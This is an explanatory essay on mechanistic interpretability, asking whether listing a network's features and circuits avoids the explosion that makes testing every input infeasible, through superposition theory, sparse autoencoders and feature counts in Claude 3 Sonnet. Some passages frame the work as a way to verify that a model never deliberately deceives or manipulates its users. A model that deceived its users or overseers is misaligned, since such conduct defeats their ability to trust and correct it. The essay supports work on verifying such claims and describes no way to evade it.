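# Does listing a neural network's features and circuits avoid the explosion that defeats listing its inputs?

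## Why researchers hope to check mechanisms instead of inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Most recent work in the field concerns language models, which read a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. Some researchers also want to be able to claim that a model will never behave in a certain harmful way, whatever the prompt. They think a list of the model's internal parts might support that claim where testing cannot.

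Researchers hope to check mechanisms instead of inputs because a network has far fewer parameters than possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ prompts a second for thirty billion years would get through about 10³⁶ of them. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain. A very large network has something like 10¹² parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine everything the network computes. The number of parameters stays the same however long the prompts get.

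### The argument from reverse engineering

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, turned this contrast into an argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He began with the curse of dimensionality, which is that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. People usually raise this as a problem for learning, since a learner seems to need exponentially many examples. Olah asked how anyone can understand a function over so large a space without spending an exponential amount of time.

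Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few input dimensions, or by studying a large network only near a single input, but neither approach supports a claim about everything a large model might do. A more serious proposal is to understand the network only on real inputs, which occupy a small part of the input space. Olah was once invested in this approach, but he argued that this part must still have a great many dimensions, because an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side, and each such possibility is another way for the input to vary.

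People who reverse engineer software face input spaces just as large, and they cope by reading the code. Someone who understands a ten-line sorting routine knows what it will do to every list without having tried any. In Olah's terms, the code is a non-exponential description of the program's behaviour, and the parameters of a neural network are likewise a finite description of the network. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) had already likened a network's weights to the compiled assembly instructions of a program. Olah thought the comparison held even for very large networks. The largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often manage to understand them eventually.

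The argument for checking mechanisms generally depends on splitting a network's internal state into parts that people can understand separately. The line of code y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Parameters are similar, since each one only describes how one internal quantity affects a later one. The internal state as a whole is a point in another high-dimensional space, so trying to understand it all at once brings back the curse of dimensionality. Programmers avoid this problem because computer memory is divided into variables that they can think about one at a time. Researchers can do without such a split in a few special cases, such as simplified language models that contain only attention layers (the layers that move information between tokens), because they can describe everything in those models in terms of inputs and outputs. For other models,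 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that without a split they saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" the space of internal states.

The analogy gives less reason for optimism than it may seem to. Olah himself expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. Even software with source code, comments and sensible variable names ships with faults that its programmers missed. Reading code lets people make claims about all inputs, but most code that people have read and understood has no guarantee that covers all inputs.

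### Neurons, features and superposition

A network computes in layers. Each layer produces a list of n numbers, called activations, for each token of the prompt, where n is the layer's width. In some layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call the positions in those lists neurons. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A list of n activations is also a point in an n-dimensional activation space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a fixed mixture of neurons.

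Neurons are the obvious candidates for the network's variables, and some do behave that way. But *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, even though it isn't detecting a subtle quality that cats and cars share. Bricken and colleagues later reported a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They also make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

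Researchers look instead for features, which are properties or intermediate results that the network itself represents or computes, such as "this text is in French". They usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, but a more precise definition has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including "cat plus car", which seems wrong. The second counts only concepts that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The vagueness matters to anyone who wants to list features, because the length of the list depends on what counts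 as one item.

Elhage and colleagues also studied superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading or computation of another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to work by hand. A layer of width 2 has to hold three features, each either absent or present with some positive strength. The features are represented by three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, each scaled by its feature's strength. Reading out a feature means taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and applying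 a ReLU. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Activations | Dot products | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are present, the readings pick out the right features at half their strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none is present, so no method of reading can tell those two cases apart. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues noted that this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important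 and equally sparse features.

We can therefore describe a layer in superposition by its width n, the number of features it represents, F, and the number active at once, k. How far F can exceed n is a separate mathematical question. An activity pattern is the set of features active on one input, and a layer may have far more possible patterns than features.

### How researchers estimate features and circuits

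In the triangle the directions are known from the start. In a trained language model nobody knows them, and researchers have to estimate them from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler model that someone trains to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues wrote the approximation as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

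where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength with which that direction is active on the input at hand. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength of the active directions, which pushes most of the f(x) to zero.

Each entry in such a dictionary is a latent, and a latent is alive if it ever activates. Many papers call latents "features". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer that word in *Circuit Tracing* because it captures the latents' computational role. The distinction still matters, because a latent is an estimate of a feature and may not match one, and because the person who trains the dictionary chooses how many entries it has. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. The reconstruction error is whatever the active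 latents fail to rebuild.

Describing a mechanism requires circuits as well as features. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation; in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found one that assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. To find circuits among latents, researchers often replace the autoencoder with a transcoder, a sparse model trained to predict a sublayer's output from its input. The transcoder replaces the nonlinear step between one set of latents and the next. Once Ameisen and colleagues had also fixed the remaining nonlinear parts at their values on a given prompt, the direct effect of one latent on a later one became linear. The size of that effect per unit of activation is a virtual weight, which researchers calculate from the two latents' directions and the network's own weights. Multiplying each virtual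 weight by the activation of its source latent gives an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and the output, on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warned that the model with transcoders substituted in may use different mechanisms from the original, so they tested their graphs by perturbing latents and checking whether the effects matched. The effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

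### The proposal to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model will never do things like "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and the most promising tool they could see was the ability to identify and enumerate all of the model's features. Researchers could then make statements that begin "for every feature in this network", which logicians call universal quantification, and so take a large step towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist. Elhage and colleagues also expected a full list to help with dangers nobody has thought of, since in a sense it would cover everything the network does, whereas a test covers only what its designer had in mind.

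Superposition makes a network's features hard to list. In a layer without it, whose features line up with its neurons, listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that produces the full list a "solution to superposition", whether it trains networks without superposition or finds the overlapping directions afterwards. The first approach proved less useful than they had hoped. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained the result with an example in which a single neuron either fires or doesn't, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln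 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. Even without superposition, then, a list of neurons need not be a list of features.

A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the proposal much more demanding than the main text suggests. With a complete list of features, it would be easy to check that a network has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but the footnote says this is not quite the right check. A model that has to represent the world will also represent its unsavoury parts. A network that can follow the plot of a spy novel presumably represents deception somewhere, and nobody should want it to lose that ability. The footnote suggests checking instead that no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, which might be, say, the circuits that choose what the model tells its user. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reports features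 that seem relevant to safety in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly says that a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits those features belong to. The paper does not claim to show that any of the features is useful for safety.

An enumeration claim has the form "no feature or circuit in this network does X", and the evidence for it is that someone has checked every item on a list of them. Whether this plan avoids the explosion that makes it infeasible to test every input depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

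A list of a million features would be very short compared with a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. But the claims called for in the footnote are about circuits, and each circuit is made of several features. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the number of possible sets of them has some 300,000 digits, which makes it far larger than the number of prompts. Most of those sets will never act together as a circuit, so the length of the list depends on how many do.

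Finding the items and checking them also takes work, and even a short list can take a lot of work to produce. Elhage and colleagues expected that for a truly large model the search would start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and might have to break it into a thousand times as many features as there are neurons. Checking a million latents at ten minutes each would take one person about eighty working years, not including any time spent on circuits.

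The last count is whether the finished check supports a claim about all inputs, which savings on the other two don't settle. A programmer can read every step of a modern cryptographic hash function, which fits on a page or two, and still have no practical way to say which input would produce a given output. Neural networks add another difficulty, because researchers estimate latents from the activations on a sample of text but want a claim that covers prompts unlike anything in the sample. Elhage and colleagues noted that features that tend to occur together often have directions that barely overlap, so a researcher could ignore superposition on a narrow enough range of inputs. They doubted that this would help with safety, which needs an account of the mechanism that holds across the full range of inputs and outside it.

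## How many features a network can store and how many it can compute

The maximum length of a list of features depends on how many features a network can have. Mathematicians have found that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but in the main case they have analysed, the number it can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of its width. If storage were the only limit, one layer could hold more features than anyone could list.

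### How many directions fit in a layer

A layer of width n has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but many more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the absolute value of the dot product of their arrows, each of length 1. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and ½ for any two arrows in the triangle.

Choosing directions at random is enough to show that a great many fit. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses a standard bound on random directions, which implies that two of them overlap by e or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−ne²/2). A set of N directions contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps this much is less than N²exp(−ne²/2). If N is no larger than exp(ne²/4), that chance is below 1, so some set of N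 directions must have every overlap below e. For a layer of width 4,096, a common size in language models, the formula guarantees these numbers:

| Every overlap below | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 10⁴⁰ |

The formula gives a minimum, and in the first row it is far below the number possible, since the space has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, which don't overlap. But the exponent is proportional to n, so doubling the width squares the guaranteed number. At width 8,192, the 28,000 directions in the second row become nearly 800 million.

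Some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among F directions in n dimensions is at least √((F − n)/(n(F − 1))). For three arrows in a plane, the bound is exactly ½. The triangle achieves this, so no other arrangement of three arrows has a smaller maximum overlap. When F is much larger than n, the bound is close to 1/√n, or 1/64 at width 4,096.

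Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a version that covers every linear readout, including those that read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Their result can be derived from a table with F rows and F columns, where each entry is how strongly the readout for the row's feature responds to the column's feature. The rows are scaled so that each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1, which makes the diagonal sum to F. Because every readout passes through n dimensions, the table has rank at most n. In any such table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most n times the sum of all the squared entries, so the squared entries sum to at least F²/n. The diagonal contributes F to that sum, so interference contributes at least F²/n − F.

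The squared interference on each reading therefore adds up to at least F/n − 1 on average. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 243, compared with a signal of 1, so linear readings can work only when features are sparse.

Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum in comparisons by Borobia and colleagues. They also measured 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of one model. Every matrix had more interference than a random set of the same shape, with a total between 0.55% and 20% above the minimum. The excess nearly vanished for autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the same model, so it seems to come from what the model learned. Formulas based on random directions therefore probably underestimate interference in trained networks slightly.

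### What reading the features back costs

When several features are active, their interference adds up, so a layer may not be readable even if every pair of features overlaps only slightly. With random directions, k active features of strength 1 push a reading up about as often as down, so most of the interference cancels and its typical size is √(k/n). To keep that small, the width n only has to grow in proportion to k. In the worst case nothing cancels, and the total is k times the overlap. The total stays below ε for every combination of k features if every overlap is below ε/k. Putting ε/k into the packing formula gives a width of 4k² ln F/ε², which grows with the square of k.

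Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that a cleverer arrangement can't remove much of the square. They required each feature to have a fixed linear readout that is accurate for every combination of up to k active features. Two features form a bad pair if the reading of one responds to the other by more than ε/k. When the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a bad pair. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are so many bad pairs that some feature's reading responds too strongly to at least 2k others. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input with those k features active pushes the reading off by more than ε.

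A network needs much less width to store the same features if the readout doesn't have to be linear. Algorithms from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, find the combination of features with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, that combination is the right one whenever at most k features are active, and a width of order k log(F/k) is enough. The table compares the widths for a million features. It leaves out constant factors and the dependence on ε, so the entries are meaningful only relative to one another.

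| How the features are read | Order of width | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, every combination | k log(F/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Linear readout, almost every combination | k log F | 138 | 276 |
| Linear readout, every combination: necessary | (k²/log k) log(F/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear readout, every combination: sufficient | k² log F | 1,382 | 5,526 |

The second row comes from Vompa, who asked for a guarantee that holds with high probability for a combination chosen in advance. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) found the same split for features that are either on or off and a readout that ends in a ReLU. When the combination of features is random, the layer works with up to about n/log F features active at once. When it must work for every combination, the limit is only about √(n/log F) for random directions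 and about √n for certain perfectly even arrangements.

Suppose a network of width 4,096 stores a million features, and each reading can be off by up to ½, the largest error at which on can still be told from off. The argument from pairwise overlaps guarantees correct readings for every combination of up to 4 active features. Vompa's formula, with no other noise, allows 26, with a 99% chance that all the readings for a given combination are right. The larger number is a better guide to how a network could work on ordinary text. But it allows rare combinations to fail, and a claim about all inputs has to cover those too, including any that an attacker might look for.

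The choice of readout also affects what researchers can find. Shi and colleagues describe a layer with one dimension and two features, each active with probability p. One feature raises the activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Applying one ReLU to the activation and another to its negative recovers both features unless they are active together. At p = 0.01, the two ReLUs explain about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains only half of it, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

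Standard sparse autoencoders read a layer with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues proved that adding such a nonlinearity doesn't greatly reduce the width needed in the worst case. Vompa points out that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can in principle run the more powerful iterative methods. A model could therefore pack its features too densely for a standard autoencoder to read, though this argument doesn't show that trained models do so.

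All these results depend strongly on k but only weakly on F, because F appears only inside a logarithm. Specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, while a layer of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Multiplying the number of possible features by a thousand would add only about a hundred bits.

### Counting what a layer can compute

A network also has to compute its features. The activations only have to identify the few features that are active on the current input, but the parameters have to determine when every feature should be active. This second requirement grows with F itself.

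Adler and Shavit (2024) turned this into a proof in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their main example, features are either on or off, and each new feature is the AND of two old ones, so it is on exactly when both of them are. The network's architecture is fixed, but for any ordered list of F pairs of old features, there must be parameters that make the network's F outputs the ANDs of those pairs.

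Each list needs its own setting of the parameters, because a network with the same setting for two different lists would give the same outputs for both and be wrong about at least one. There must therefore be at least as many settings as lists. A million input features form about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so specifying one pair takes log₂(5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 38.9 bits. For a list of a million different pairs, the parameters need about 3.9 × 10⁷ bits. A few lists might have shorter settings, but almost all need at least this many bits.

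The argument makes no assumptions about how the network works, so it holds for any activation function or wiring. Adler and Shavit converted the result into a width by assuming a fixed number of square n × n matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The example needs about 2.4 million 16-bit parameters, which fit in one matrix of width 1,559. A layer can therefore compute far more features than it has neurons.

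In general, computing F ANDs takes a number of bits proportional to F log F, and a layer of width n has a number of bits proportional to n², so F can be at most of order n²/log n. For one matrix of width 4,096 with 16-bit weights and as many input features as outputs, the limit is about six million ANDs. The same width has room for at least 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of ANDs it can compute grows less than quadratically. Adler and Shavit describe this as an exponential gap.

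About half of the bits in the example specify the order of the outputs, but a list of features has no natural order. If only the set of ANDs matters, the total falls from 3.9 × 10⁷ bits to about 2.0 × 10⁷, which barely changes the conclusion.

A more serious worry is that real networks make mistakes. Adler and Shavit let the network be wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of its test inputs, and counted only lists whose correct outputs differ on more than twice that fraction of the inputs. Even with the errors, the network's outputs are closer to those for the right list than to those for any other, much as a receiver can correct a garbled message if the possible messages differ enough. The requirement is still of order F log F when the outputs are ordered. When they are not, the proof with errors gives only order F, so the limit on features loosens from n²/log n to n².

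Adler and Shavit used one test input for each listed pair, with only those two features on. If they had used every possible pair, almost all the right answers could have been "off", and a network that computed nothing could have passed.

### Networks that come close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. It computes any list of F ANDs with on the order of √F log F neurons, which is within a factor of about √(log F) of the minimum. For a million ANDs, that is around 14,000 neurons, before constant factors.

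Their network first reads approximate values of the input features from the overlapping directions that store them. It then computes most ANDs using channels, each a random subset of the neurons. Both inputs of an AND feed into every neuron in its channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1. If both inputs are on, these neurons receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one is on, they receive 0, and if neither is on, they receive −1, so the ReLU gives a positive output only when both are on. Channels share neurons, which causes interference, but averaging over a whole channel reduces it and a threshold then removes what remains. Inputs that feed into a large number of ANDs would cause too much interference, so the network handles them differently. The final outputs are exact, so such layers can be stacked without errors building up.

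The basic construction assumes that at most two input features are active at a time. Adler and Shavit extend it to v active features, but this multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of input features. Even for v = 10, the extended construction would need more neurons than a simple network with one neuron for each of the million ANDs. The lower limit and the best known network are therefore close only when very few features are active.

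*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, computing the AND of every pair of m features at once. With a million features, there are too many pairs to give each its own neuron. In the paper's design, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons that receive both features in a pair approximates the AND of that pair. If only one of the two is on, along with an unrelated feature, a neuron in this average fires wrongly only if it also receives the unrelated feature, and few do. The error stays small as long as few features are active.

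When each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of log m. But Shi and colleagues work out that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million, just 20 times fewer than one neuron per pair of features. When the input features are themselves in superposition, the theorem gives a width of about √m, ignoring logarithms, although the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3).

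A layer of width n could then handle about n² input features, and around n⁴/2 pairwise ANDs could be read from it. With the figure from the abstract, the number of ANDs would be around n³/2. Either number is much larger than n²/log n, and larger than the number of parameters in an n × n matrix. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's proof, because the task of computing all pairs is always the same, so the parameters don't have to record which pairs someone chose.

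Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. For each pair of features, the readout adds the activations of the neurons on which the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Nobody trained this layer to compute any of the ANDs, and no later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues concluded that finding a concept with a probe or a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model uses it.

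In a deep network, the small errors in these readings would grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternated the AND layers with layers that clean up the stored features. This lets a network of width n imitate a logical circuit with about n^1.5 features at each step, provided that few are active at any one step. The network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs, which is harmless for most purposes but not for a claim about all inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

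### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In an encouraging early result, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its input features, and found that when the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between them. In some places, one neuron wrongly excited an output and another cancelled the effect.

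Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that arose from later experiments on a similar task. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the features a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this strategy gives, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

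Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network's input passed through a fixed random embedding, and a residual connection carried it around the neurons to the output. They showed algebraically that this changed the task to, in effect, producing the ReLU of each feature plus a small linear mixture of all the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage over the obvious strategy disappeared, even when they took a network that already had the advantage and trained it further. The advantage also rose and fell as they varied the amount of mixing. The original result therefore no longer shows what it seemed to, although their curves come from single training runs and they did not fully explain how the network uses the mixture.

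Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixture and changed how training measures error. With squared error, the network again served half of the features and dropped the others. With higher powers, which penalize a few large errors more heavily relative to many small ones, it spread its errors across all 100 features. In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network was computing with shared neurons, though its outputs were about a fifth too small.

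Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect in 400 small networks. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error had close to the minimum possible interference between features, while those trained on squared error had at least 18 times the minimum. So whether a network learns to compute in superposition seems to depend on both the loss and the number of neurons. These results may not hold for language models, which developers train on a different loss, cross-entropy.

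There is also some evidence for the mechanism in Adler and Shavit's construction. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later studied two-layer networks trained on sparse AND formulas, and found patterns in the signs of the weights that matched the construction's channels. They call this method "feature channel coding". Like the other experiments, this one shows that ordinary training can find such a solution in a small network on a suitable task.

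### Can a network have more features than parameters?

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. A model with 10¹² parameters at 16 bits has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it used them all for pairwise ANDs, at roughly 75 bits each, it could compute about 2 × 10¹¹ features. That is far fewer than the number of possible prompts, but at ten minutes per feature, listing them would take about 17 million working years, compared with eighty for a million latents.

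The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, though. It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in a large family, whereas a trained model computes one particular function. Some functions have very short descriptions, and the proof doesn't limit how many features such a function could involve.

Adler and Shavit suggest a way to extend the argument to language models. If training on two different shuffles of the same text always gave noticeably different models, the parameters would need enough bits to tell the shuffles apart. They don't prove that different shuffles give different models, and for the largest models this can't always be true. Telling apart all the shuffles of a ten-trillion-word text would take at least about 10¹⁴ bits, several times more than the trillion-parameter model has, so many different shuffles would have to lead to the same model.

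Fixed precision is a more reasonable assumption, because real models store each parameter in a fixed number of bits. With unlimited precision, a single parameter could encode any amount of information.

The layer constructed by Hänni and colleagues shows more directly where the inference fails. It has about n² parameters and between n³ and n⁴ readable ANDs, so readable features can outnumber parameters. The number of parameters instead limits how many features a network can specify independently of each other. The ANDs all follow from one general recipe. If a later layer needed an arbitrary selection of them, it would have to use parameters to pick them out, and the counting argument would apply again.

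Whether the extra ANDs belong on a list depends on what the list is for. A short multiplication program can multiply any pair of numbers without having a separate part for each product. Similarly, an analyst may accurately describe thousands of combinations of a network's features even though the network has no separate mechanism for each one. This matters for an enumeration claim because the harmful case could be one of those combinations, and a complete list of the independently specified features could have no entry for it.

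## How many features have been found, and whether the list has a definite length

The number of features a network could compute is only an upper limit on the length of the list. Researchers have to search a trained model to find out how many it has. In one layer of one large model, they found about 12 million latents and thought they were probably still far from a complete list. The list may have no definite length, because the number of latents depends partly on the network and partly on the size of the dictionary, and nobody knows how to separate the two effects.

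### Twelve million latents in one layer

That search is now more than two years old. In May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and it was an open question whether sparse autoencoders would work on a commercial one. The team trained them on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, at a point halfway through the model. They made three dictionaries:

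| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The team counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive on a sample of ten million tokens. This test is rough, because a useful latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would usually be counted as dead. But the team saw dead latents mainly as a fault that better training might reduce. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

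To see how much of the model's knowledge the latents covered, the team looked for latents that matched particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then decided whether any explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, but "especially Richard Feynman" barely did. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them.

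The team thought it quite likely that even the one layer they had studied had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They had no estimate of the total and didn't know how they would recognise a complete set. They expected that finding every feature in every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

Two commenters on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes posted soon after the study came out, guessed at the total number of features. One assumed that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of its residual stream's width, which would suggest 67 million features if Claude 3 Sonnet's width were about 8,200. The other supposed that a model with 70 billion parameters memorises about 6 billion bits and that each feature accounts for 12 bits, which gives 500 million. Anthropic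 has not published the model's size, so both estimates combine these assumptions with a guessed size. The second commenter also doubted that sparse autoencoders would work with so many latents.

Counting the features in a whole network raises another problem, because the same feature can appear in many layers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. One set has 78 autoencoders, three for each layer of a small model. Researchers trained each one separately, so many of them probably have latents for the same features, and adding up their latents would count those features more than once. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this by using cross-layer transcoders, which share one set of latents across all layers.

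### The frequency rule

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also examined why some concepts had latents and others didn't. It used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Each had a single-word name with few other common meanings, so the paper could estimate how often the concept occurred in text like the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, while very rare ones usually had none.

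In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest dictionary, this frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the dictionaries roughly coincided.

If the rule continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will get its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. The team speculated that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n times as common as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, a dictionary that captured the N most common concepts would include those down to a frequency proportional to 1/N, which matches the rule.

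Training such a dictionary would take a great deal of computation. The team reasoned that if an autoencoder has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features it learns. The computation needed is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would grow with the square of the number of latents. A billion is about 83 times 12 million, so training the larger dictionary would take nearly 7,000 times as much computation.

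The rule is a problem for anyone trying to exclude rare behaviour. A mechanism that matters only in unusual circumstances may be active on almost no ordinary text, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text would pick it up last. The team couldn't tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the model's training data or the autoencoder's, because the two were so similar. If it is the autoencoder's, researchers can choose text in which the feature they want is common. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* described an autoencoder trained only on chess games, whose latents were all about chess. Choosing the text this way might help researchers who already know what to look for, but it wouldn't help them find dangers that nobody has thought of.

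However, a concept without its own latent may still be present in the rebuilt activations. The team's example was New York City, which a model could specify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The model may likewise represent some of the missing London boroughs only as combinations of more general features, in which case the dictionary was less incomplete than the 60% suggests. The borough test therefore can't show how many features were missing unless we know which concepts have their own features in the model.

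### How larger dictionaries divide things up

A larger dictionary divides some of a smaller one's entries and also adds new ones. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this splitting. The new latents point in similar directions to the old one but respond to more specific things. The two larger dictionaries also had latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, such as a group for earthquakes. The 12 million alive latents are therefore a mixture of discoveries and subdivisions, and anyone counting features would have to decide whether San Francisco is one item or eleven.

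Training might lead an autoencoder to divide features more finely than the network does. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" by two perpendicular directions, and both features are active at strength 1 when the text mentions a red square. A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds the activations with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing diagonally between the two directions could rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalises total strength, a dictionary with spare latents will do better if it uses one for red squares, even though the network has no separate feature for them.

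Grindrod gives a similar example, in which a small dictionary has five latents (circle, square, red, blue and green) and a larger one has six, one for each coloured shape. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with more properties, because the number of parts grows by addition and the number of combinations by multiplication. Ten properties that each take ten values give 100 parts and 10¹⁰ combinations. A dictionary large enough to list combinations could therefore bring back the explosion that researchers hoped to avoid by listing features. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for each training example would reconstruct all the examples perfectly but explain nothing about them.

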